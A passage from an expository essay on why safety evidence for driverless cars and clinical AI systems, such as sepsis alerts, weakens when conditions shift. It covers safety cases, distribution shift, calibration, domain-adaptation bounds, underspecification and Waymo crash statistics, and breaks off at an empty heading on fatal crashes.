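# The Validity of AI Safety Evidence in Changing Environments, from Urban Driving to Patient Care

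## What a safety claim says and what supports it

Developers of AI systems for driving and medicine support their safety claims with evidence such as crash records, simulations and studies of past patients. They gather that evidence at particular times, in particular places and with particular users. Cities and hospitals keep changing afterwards, as when a council rebuilds a junction, a laboratory replaces its analysers or doctors adopt a new treatment. The old results may then no longer show how safely the AI system works, even if the system itself has not changed since its last test.

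In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Ibrahim Habli (2024), a safety researcher at the University of York, argued that the many-sided context of AI challenges the robustness of safety evidence and often weakens its validity in constantly changing environments, such as urban driving and patient-centric healthcare delivery. The published version (Habli, 2025) keeps the argument but uses a different example, patient triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care). Neither version reports a measurement, so studies of a given system are needed to show how far this general thesis holds for it.

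Habli uses "context" to cover other software, hardware such as CT scanners, the physical surroundings, the people who work with the system, and the social and political setting, such as a health service that relies on technology because it is short of staff. Context is part of Habli's definition of safety, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. Whether a risk is acceptable is a social judgement, and the people exposed to it should have a part in making it. Because the definition concerns the use of AI, a model can be called safe only for a particular use, and the same software can be safe in one hospital but unsafe in another.

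### Claims, arguments and evidence

In many dangerous industries, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The United Nations regulation of June 2026 on driverless cars also takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The method has critics, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no robust evidence that it is an effective way of regulating, and that it can become a paperwork exercise.

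The claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out false, such as "this system is acceptably safe here". The evidence consists of test results, operating records and analyses. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and an assumption is anything the argument depends on but takes as given. People often leave the argument out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for general-purpose AI in which no argument links the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The omission matters because test results describe the past and a safety claim is mostly about the future, so an argument has to connect them, and it usually relies on assumptions to do so.

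*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety outright from claims that safety holds only within defined operating boundaries. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, both claims and evidence are valid only in a specific context.

### Two claims and their assumptions

An operator might claim that its robotaxi is acceptably safe on certain streets because, over a year of driving there, its rate of serious crashes was below the agreed limit. The crash records support the claim that last year's rate was low enough, but the argument also assumes that next year's driving will be like last year's, and the records don't support that.

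Another example is the claim "this sepsis alert is acceptably safe on these wards". Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alert is a model that reads each patient's electronic record and notifies a nurse when the estimated risk passes a threshold. Suppose the evidence is a study of last year's patients, in which the model flagged most sepsis cases hours before a doctor diagnosed them. The argument from this evidence to the claim has more steps than in the previous example. The nurse must notice the alert and act on it, earlier treatment must help, and the benefit must outweigh the harm from needless antibiotics. All of this must also still be true next year. The table lists the assumptions behind each claim.

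| Matter | Robotaxi on these streets | Sepsis alert on these wards |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Junctions, signs and speed limits match those of the test year | The wards admit similar patients with similar infections |
| Frequency | Rain, darkness and crowds are about as common as before | Sepsis is about as common as before |
| Equipment | Sensors stay clean and aligned, and maps stay current | Laboratory values arrive in the same units, with the same delay |
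| People | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians treat the car as they did | Nurses read the alert and have time to respond |
| Procedures | Police and road crews direct traffic in ways the car can follow | Staff order blood tests at the same points in a patient's care |
| Records | The operator learns of every serious crash | Doctors diagnose and record sepsis by the same definition |
| System | The software is the version behind the crash records | The model and its threshold are those of the study |

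Some of these assumptions are false from the first day of use. Habli and colleagues describe a study of how intensive care staff give intravenous infusions. Under the standard procedure, the nurse waits for a written prescription. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, the nurse may go ahead on spoken advice and receive the prescription later. A designer who knew only the standard procedure could build a system that requires an electronic prescription first, which would stop nurses from acting on spoken advice when patients need it.

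### Permitted conditions and their frequency

Developers of driving systems record part of such a list as the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they designed the system to operate, such as road types, speeds and weather. The standard definition comes from SAE J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. *Setting AI in context* (2022) finds that this definition leaves much room for interpretation, both about what belongs in an ODD and about how to argue that the description is complete. The nearest counterpart in medicine is the intended use, which specifies the medical purpose, patients, users and setting for which a regulator has approved a clinical system or researchers have validated it. AI Clinician, a research system that advises on sepsis treatment, has a narrow intended use. It advises only on fluids and vasopressors (drugs that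 raise blood pressure), for intensive care patients who meet the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis.

An ODD and an intended use both describe which conditions are allowed, but not how often each condition occurs. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), for example, represents a system's operational domain as a set of combinations of attribute values, which does not include how often each combination occurs.

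*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test pictures, using an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where the ratio of dogs to cats is about 3 to 4, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly and used only pictures within the permitted domain.

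The same arithmetic applies to the robotaxi. Suppose it has one serious crash per million miles on dry roads and four on wet roads, and its ODD includes both. If 5% of its miles are wet, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 per million miles. If 25% are wet, the rate is 1.75, about 50% higher, even though the car drives no worse in either condition and has never left its ODD.

Wiesbrock therefore proposes assigning a probability of occurrence to each class of situation in the ODD, and drawing or weighting test cases accordingly. Ideally, testers would keep splitting the classes until the system was equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of the frequencies is still better than none. The frequencies also need updating, since a city's share of wet miles or of cyclists can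 change from year to year.

### The semantic gap

A written description of the conditions can also omit things its writers would have wanted to include. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. "Drive safely through town" and "treat the patient" are intentions that engineers have to turn into something concrete enough to build and test.

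Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes: complex and unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Surroundings widen the gap partly because there are too many situations to list. Ten features of a street with five possible values each already give almost ten million combinations, without counting anything that moves. The situations also change over time. In cities, new forms of transport appear and people adapt their behaviour to automated vehicles. In intensive care, new treatments and new bacteria appear, and doctors already disagree about the best practice for sepsis.

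AI Clinician's specification leaves out relevant information. It reduces each patient to one of 750 states, computed from 48 variables over a four-hour window, and excludes the patient's earlier history and what a doctor sees at the bedside. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much.

A machine learning model can learn from examples what nobody managed to write down, but Burton and colleagues argue that someone must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, almost identical frame.

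Developers can restrict the task, for example to a mapped part of a city in limited weather, but this makes the system less useful. They can also add functions as deployment exposes what is missing. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of software that detects sirens, works out their direction and distinguishes real ones from fakes, but expresses doubt that such additions will catch up with the new cases that keep arising in an open world. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) include in "assurance uncertainty" the question of whether a safety argument remains valid as the system, its environment and society's expectations about tolerable risk all change. On that view, a safety case could fail even if the crash rate stayed the same, because people had come to expect a lower one.

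### Three kinds of validity

A good test result can fail to support a safety claim because the measurement was unsound, because the test measured something other than safety, or because the result does not hold elsewhere or later. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes these as problems of internal, construct and external validity, respectively.

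A study has internal validity if its evidence and design justify its conclusion within the setting studied. Testing AI Clinician's advice on real patients might have harmed them, so its developers used past records to estimate how its recommendations would have compared with clinicians' actual decisions. They assumed that each clinician's decision depended only on the patient's present state. Burton and colleagues object that clinical decisions are more complex. If they are right, the estimate could be wrong even for the patients in those records.

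Construct validity concerns whether the quantity measured is the one the claim is about. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries shorten the time clinicians spend on documentation. The trial establishes that the summaries save time, but not that they preserve clinical meaning or lead to safe care. For the robotaxi, a count of injury crashes omits cases where a stalled car delays an ambulance. For the sepsis alert, "the alert finds 80% of cases" could describe very different systems, depending on how sepsis is defined. Burton and colleagues note that definitions before Sepsis-3 risked labeling almost every hospital patient septic.

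External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Mukundan and colleagues apply it to populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows. They cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models had performed strongly when tested alone, but that result did not hold when people used them. Participants with a model's help identified the relevant conditions less accurately than participants who used their usual resources. Even a well-run randomised trial supports a claim only about the intervention, outcome and setting that it tested. The changing environments Habli describes threaten external validity more directly than other kinds of validity, and several kinds of shift in the cases a system meets can cause it to fail.

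### Discrimination and calibration

Studies of clinical prediction models mainly report discrimination and calibration, and a change of setting can worsen one without affecting the other. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequencies.

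Suppose a model scores ten patients for their risk of sepsis. The two who develop it had scores of 60% and 30%. Of the other eight, one had a score of 40% and seven had 10%. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, and the model ranks 15 of these pairs correctly, missing only the pair with scores of 30% and 40%. The AUROC is the fraction ranked correctly, 15/16, or about 0.94. The ten scores add up to two expected cases, and two occurred, so the model is also well calibrated on average. If a model gave all ten patients a score of 20%, its scores would also add up to two expected cases, but they would not distinguish between patients, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

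With larger samples, researchers fit a line relating predicted to observed risk on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. An intercept above 0, with the slope held at 1, means the predictions are too low overall.

Suppose that ten patients at a second hospital have the same outcomes, but a difference in record-keeping halves every score. The AUROC is still 0.94 because the order of the patients is the same, but the scores predict one case of sepsis where two occur. If nurses visit every patient who scores above 25%, they visit three patients at the first hospital, including both who develop sepsis. At the second hospital, they visit one patient and miss one of the two sepsis cases.

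## How a change in conditions weakens test results

A test estimates the average harm over the cases in the test, whereas a safety claim concerns the average over the cases the system will meet in use. To write this down, let x be the system's input, such as a camera picture or a patient's record, and let y be the fact that matters, such as whether a pedestrian is present or whether the patient has sepsis. Let L(x, y) be the harm that follows when the system responds to x and the truth is y. If P(x, y) is the share of each kind of case in the test, the expected harm there is

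R(P) = Σ P(x, y) × L(x, y),

where Σ means adding up over all kinds of case. The claim concerns R(Q), which is the same sum with the shares in use, Q(x, y). Anyone who treats the test result as the answer for use makes an error of

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] × L(x, y).

A bigger test makes the estimate of R(P) more precise but does not change this error. The error is large when the mix moves towards cases that the system handles much worse than average, and zero if the system does equally well on all cases. The formula also assumes that L stays fixed. If nurses start to ignore sepsis alerts, the same case leads to more harm, and the old result is wrong even though P and Q are identical.

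### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y, changes. They can split it into P(x) × P(y | x), where P(x) is how common each input is and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is given that input. They can also split it into P(y) × P(x | y), where P(y) is how common each outcome is and P(x | y) is how likely each input is given that outcome.

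In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. In a prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now implies a different outcome. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives similar definitions for safety engineers, except that its "label shift" also includes the arrival of a new category of object. A prevalence shift changes P(y | x) too, because when a disease becomes rarer, it becomes less likely for any given set of symptoms. Bayes' rule gives the new probability once the new prevalence is known, but there is no similar formula for a concept shift.

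The table gives an example of each from driving and medicine. The night-driving example comes from Hodge and colleagues. The clinical examples of covariate and prevalence shift come from van Amsterdam's *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024).

| Shift | Driving | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | A car whose developers trained it on daytime pictures starts to drive at night. The pictures are darker, but what a given picture implies is the same. | A model of heart risk moves from a general practice to a diabetes clinic. More patients have diabetes, but the risk at a given age and diabetes status is the same. |
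| Prevalence | A route now passes a stadium. Pedestrians are more common but look the same. | A model that finds strokes on brain scans moves to a stroke centre. Strokes are more common but look the same on a scan. |
| Concept | A city bans right turns on red. A car waiting at the light looks the same but is now less likely to pull out. | A hospital adopts a better treatment. Patients with the same test results are now less likely to die. |

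Real changes usually involve more than one type of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify the import of an American car to Britain as a covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. But an oncoming car on the right-hand side of the road also means something different in the two countries, which is a concept shift. They give the same covariate classification to a temperature module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. This mismatch changes both the readings and what a reading of 35 implies about ice on the road.

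The type of shift determines which test statistics remain valid. Sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model flags), specificity (the share of non-cases that it does not flag) and the AUROC depend on the distribution of inputs given the outcome, P(x | y). A pure prevalence shift therefore leaves them unchanged. Calibration depends on P(y | x), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under a pure covariate shift, provided the new setting contains no inputs that were absent from the old one.

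Van Amsterdam connects this to the direction of cause and effect. A diagnostic model infers a cause (the disease) from its effects (the symptoms). When such a model moves to a new clinic, the main change is usually in how common the disease is, so discrimination should hold but calibration should not. A prognostic model predicts a future effect from present causes such as age, so the opposite should happen. Therefore, if discrimination and calibration are both the same at a second hospital, the two hospitals probably have similar patients, and the result is weak evidence that the model would work for different ones.

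To test the theory, van Amsterdam reused data on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, the relative change in AUROC between the original study and the later one had about eight times the variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic models. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data did not cover calibration. Reviews of diagnostic models also find that sensitivity and specificity do vary with prevalence. Clinicians call this the spectrum effect. One likely reason is that a clinic with more disease also sees more advanced disease, which looks different.

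### Fewer cases, more false alarms

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a change in prevalence changes the share of alerts that are correct, known as the positive predictive value. Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients on the test wards have sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis, and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 patients without sepsis, so 80 of its 170 alerts, or about 47%, are correct.

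Now suppose prevalence falls to 2%. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis, and the model flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis, so only 16 of the 114 alerts, or about 14%, are correct. Nurses now answer about six false alarms for each correct alert, up from about one, even though the model ranks patients as well as before. A safety argument that relies on nurses taking alerts seriously could fail for this reason alone.

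*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which eleven teams trained models to find early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can become cancer) in pictures of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. About 5% of the 3,095 training pictures showed neoplasia, but the organisers scored the models on samples with one neoplasia picture per hundred normal ones, to match routine check-ups. They measured the positive predictive value (the share of flagged pictures that show neoplasia) at a sensitivity of 90%. At 1% prevalence, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of only about 8%. Several models ranked pictures well overall, but most had a low positive predictive value.

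Prevalence explains only part of the poor results. A team from the University of Tokyo measured an average AUROC of 0.95 in cross-validation, where developers repeatedly hold back part of the training data for testing. On a separate development set, the AUROC was 0.77, and barely 1% of the flagged pictures showed neoplasia. A change in prevalence alone cannot lower the AUROC, so the pictures must also have differed in some other way. The team blamed imaging conditions and differences between hospitals. Another team found a similar gap but suspected a flaw in its own test, because some pictures from its earlier training data may also have been in the competition's data.

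If only the prevalence has changed, developers can correct the predicted risks without collecting new diagnoses for each patient. They multiply the predicted odds of disease by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. In the sepsis example, the odds that a patient with an alert had sepsis were 80 to 90, or 0.89. The prevalence odds fell from 0.111 to 0.0204, a factor of 0.184, and 0.89 × 0.184 gives odds of 0.163, which is a probability of 14%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) proposes a similar workflow for medical images that needs only an estimate of prevalence in the new setting. The correction adjusts the predicted risks to the new prevalence and allows a hospital to choose a better threshold, but it does not make the model better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

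### Reweighting the results to a new mix

Engineers can make a similar correction for a covariate shift. Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi has 0.2 failures per million miles in dry weather and 2.0 in heavy rain. If 2% of its test miles were rainy, its overall failure rate in the test was about 0.24 per million miles. If 15% of miles are rainy in the next city, the rate there is 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 2.0 = 0.47, about twice as high.

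To calculate the second figure from the test, engineers first divide the test miles into classes, here dry and rainy, and work out the failure rate in each. They then use weather records to find how common each class is in the new city, which requires no driving. Finally, they multiply each class's failure rate by its new share and add up the results. Equivalently, they could weight each test mile by Q(x)/P(x), its class's share in the new mix divided by its share in the old. Each rainy mile would count 0.15/0.02 = 7.5 times, and each dry mile 0.85/0.98 = 0.87 times. Analysts use much the same method to adjust human crash benchmarks to the roads that a driverless fleet uses.

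The large weight on rainy miles makes the prediction unreliable if the test included few of them. If the test covered 10 million miles, only 200,000 of them were rainy, and at 2.0 failures per million the engineers should expect 0.4 failures in the rain. There is about a 67% chance that they saw none, in which case they would estimate the rainy rate as zero and predict 0.17 failures per million miles for the new city, when the true figure is 0.47. To expect ten rainy failures, they would need 5 million rainy miles, which means 250 million test miles if only 2% are rainy. Deliberately testing in the rain would take far fewer miles.

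Reweighting fails for conditions that never occurred in testing. If it snows in the new city but never snowed in the old one, P(x) is zero for snow, so calculating the weight requires dividing by zero, and there is no failure rate to multiply. The engineers have to test in snow, keep the car off the road when it snows, or find some other argument that it is safe. Broad classes can hide the same problem. If all the rain during testing was drizzle, the test provides no evidence about downpours, even though the rainy class is not empty.

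Concept shift makes reweighting fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the new city uses road paint that disappears under reflections when wet, and the failure rate in rain is 6.0 instead of 2.0. The true overall rate is then 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 6.0 = 1.07. The reweighted estimate is still 0.47, because the weights correct for how often it rains but not for the higher failure rate in rain. Neither the old test results nor the weather records would reveal the error.

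### A bound on error in the new setting

Instead of assuming that P(y | x) is unchanged, one could ask how large the error in a new setting might be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for models that sort inputs into two classes. They call the old setting the source, S, and the new one the target, T. The error ε is the expected harm R when every wrong classification counts as 1 and every right one as 0. For any model h in a set of candidate models H,

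ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side, ε_T(h), is the model's error in the new setting, which the developers want to know. The term ε_S(h) is its error in the old setting, which an ordinary test estimates.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the inputs in the two settings differ in ways that affect models of this type. Any two models in H disagree with each other at some rate in the old setting and at some rate in the new one. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models, so ½ d lies between 0 and 1. Calculating these rates doesn't require the correct answers, so developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, such as pictures from a car that has driven through the new city. In practice they approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurately the classifier does this, the larger the estimated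 divergence. When d is estimated from a finite sample, the theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single model in H can have across both settings. Ben-David and colleagues call the model that achieves it the ideal joint hypothesis, h\*. If λ is large, no model in H does well in both settings, and success in the old setting is weak evidence of success in the new one.

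The proof starts from the fact that, in the new setting, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds the rate in the old setting by at most ½ d. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new setting is therefore at most its error in the old setting, plus ½ d, plus λ, the sum of the errors of h\* in the two settings.

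For example, if the old error is 4%, ½ d is 10% and λ is 3%, the error in the new city is at most 17%. The true error might be 4% or lower, because the bound covers the worst case. A flexible neural network can easily distinguish pictures of two cities, so ½ d may be close to 1 and the bound may then be useless.

The more basic difficulty is λ. One of its two terms is the error of h\* in the new setting, which nobody can measure without knowing the right answers there. Unlabelled pictures of the new city show which situations occur but not the right answer for each. Two cities could produce identical pictures and still differ in whether a waiting car is about to turn. Both *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) say that this part of such bounds cannot be estimated. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024)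 discusses bounds without λ, but they replace it with the error that one setting's labelling rule would make in the other, which also depends on the right answers in the new setting. Developers therefore have to obtain some labelled outcomes from the new setting or argue on other grounds that λ is small.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how badly a model can perform when developers attend only to the terms they can estimate. Many methods train a model to convert inputs into an internal form that looks the same in both settings, which makes d small. In their example, old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −½. New inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is right for all old and new inputs,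 so λ is 0.

Adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the right answer is now "yes" above ½ for old inputs and below ½ for new ones, so a model that is right about every old input is wrong about every new one. The conversion has raised λ from 0 to 1, but a developer without labels from the new setting would see perfectly matched inputs and a perfect test score.

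### Causal assumptions that permit a transfer

Judging whether a result still holds requires some knowledge of how the setting works. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, provide a way to write this knowledge down and check what follows from it. They observe that researchers usually list threats to external validity but seldom state the assumptions under which a result would carry over.

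Their method uses a selection diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first affects the second. A square labelled S points to every variable whose mechanism, the process that produces it, might differ between the two populations. Omitting an arrow from S to a variable is therefore a claim that its mechanism is the same in both.

In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram is:

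- S → age
- age → treatment
- age → outcome
- treatment → outcome

The arrow from age to treatment reflects the fact that, outside a trial, older people seek treatment more often. Randomisation removes that arrow. The only remaining path from S to the outcome then runs through age, so once the researchers hold age fixed, the difference between the cities has no way to affect the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call age "S-admissible" in this case, and the researchers may take the effect at each age from the trial and weight it by New York's ages:

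P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

Here z is age, the asterisk marks New York, and do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment instead of observing who received it. Suppose the treatment prevents 2 deaths per 100 younger patients and 6 per 100 older ones. If 30% of patients in Los Angeles are older, it prevents 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 deaths per 100 there. If half of the patients in New York are older, it prevents 4.0 per 100 there. This is the same calculation as for the rainy miles, but the diagram shows that it is justified because no arrow runs from S to the outcome.

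The same diagram applies to a trial of the sepsis alert, with "alert" in place of "treatment". If the second hospital has older patients but is otherwise alike, its staff can reweight the trial results by age. If it also has too few nurses to answer alerts promptly, S also points at the outcome, and holding age fixed no longer blocks every path. The alert's effect at a given age may then differ between the hospitals, and if it does, reweighting by age would give the wrong answer.

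A hospital could sometimes correct a trial's result for its own conditions by measuring the step that differs. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a variable that lies between treatment and outcome, such as a biological marker. For the alert, this could be the time until a patient receives antibiotics. If the hospitals differ only in how quickly staff respond, researchers can take the effect at each response time from the trial and weight it by how often that response time occurs at the second hospital, with and without an alert. This also assumes that nothing else influences both who gets an alert and how soon treatment starts. In ordinary records, the sickest patients might well have both more alerts and faster treatment, so the hospital might need a small trial of its own.

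An analyst cannot choose the right diagram from statistics alone. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and found that it differs between the cities. Skill changes with age but has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers learn languages earlier and the ages are the same, but not if the ages differ. The data on skill, treatment and outcome could be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method depends on the analyst knowing, at least roughly, where the populations differ. An analyst who knows nothing about this has to draw an arrow from S to every variable, and then no experimental result carries over.

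### Models with equal test scores

In machine learning, the same training process can produce many models with the same test score, and these models may behave differently once conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a process underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

A simple example is a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. A modeller can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 1.5%.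 The modeller's forecast can depend on the arbitrary values from which the fitting software starts.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks intended for practical use. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers that set some of their starting values. Their scores varied little on the ordinary test set, but more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar set had only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

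Researchers trained 15 versions of a kidney injury model on hospital records, and all had almost the same test scores. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, to see how much each version relied on hospital routine instead of the patient's physiology. Performance fell by different amounts for different versions. Even when two versions differed only in their random starting values, the shift altered their decisions for mostly different patients and times. The researchers also built 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure that did about equally well for British people. A score's rank in that group barely predicted its rank for people of other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135).

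Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Any model that scored well on those data would have used the ink, so all of them would fail without it. With underspecification, some of the models would have worked in the new setting, but the test score doesn't show which ones. Scale did not remove the problem in their experiments. A larger image classifier with much more pre-training was more accurate on unusual pictures than a standard one, but its copies still differed far more on those pictures than on the ordinary test.

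Later work supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In the Barrett's competition, one team averaged ten networks with different random starting values and still reported that its results were sensitive to those values and to how it split the data. Another team averaged 25 networks and saw large differences between the parts of the data it held back. Chance accounts for some of this, because there were only 158 positive training pictures. Unlike D'Amour and colleagues, Jaspers and colleagues also did not compare models with equal test scores. Mukundan and colleagues argue more generally that when two explanations fit all the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is correct. They add that randomly dividing one dataset into training and test sets can leave the same misleading clue in both.

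A different kind of evidence can distinguish between such models, such as pictures from another camera or knowledge of which blood tests ought to matter. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour that a use requires. They also warn that the result applies only to the particular trained model, not to the method that produced it. If a hospital's supplier retrains its eye disease model, it therefore has to repeat the test on pictures from an unfamiliar camera, even if the new model was trained on the same pictures as the old one and gets the same score.

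## What driverless mileage shows, and for which roads

Because models with equal test scores can behave differently in use, developers also count how often a driving system crashes on real roads. Serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record supports a claim about them.

### Miles needed without an event

Suppose a driving system has a probability r of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the fleet needs a clean record so long that a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so

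n ≈ 3 / r.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The result is 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. With one death, the same claim would need about 435 million miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that a system is 20% safer than human drivers, a developer would need more than 11 billion miles.

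Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving before release to show that their vehicles were safe, as measured by deaths and injuries. At its current rate of more than 4 million miles a week, the largest driverless fleet would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles. But it carries the public on those miles, so the evidence still comes after release.

The formula uses the same r for every mile. If r varies, the chance of a clean record depends on the sum of r over all the miles, so 3/n is an upper limit on the average rate over the miles the fleet drove. To apply this limit to next year, the developer has to assume that the system and the mix of conditions will stay the same. The human rate can change too, and Kalra and Paddock call it a "moving target". It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, when 173 million clean miles would have been enough.

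### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo publishes the crashes and mileage of its driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

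| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the crash counts can be calculated. For injuries, 841 fewer crashes is a reduction of 82.12%, so the expected number at the human rate is 841 / 0.8212 = 1,024, and the fleet had 183. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as random counts (a Poisson distribution) and the human rate as exact, so they do not include any error in the human rate. Waymo's (2026) announcement that at least 841 people had avoided injury depended on the estimate of 1,024 crashes.

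Two of the three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each of the other cities, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. By the 3/n rule, 67.1 million miles without a serious crash in Los Angeles support a claim that the rate is below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. Atlanta's 8.6 million miles support only a claim that the rate is below 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22 there. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and would have a 15% chance of having none.

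### Fatal crashes

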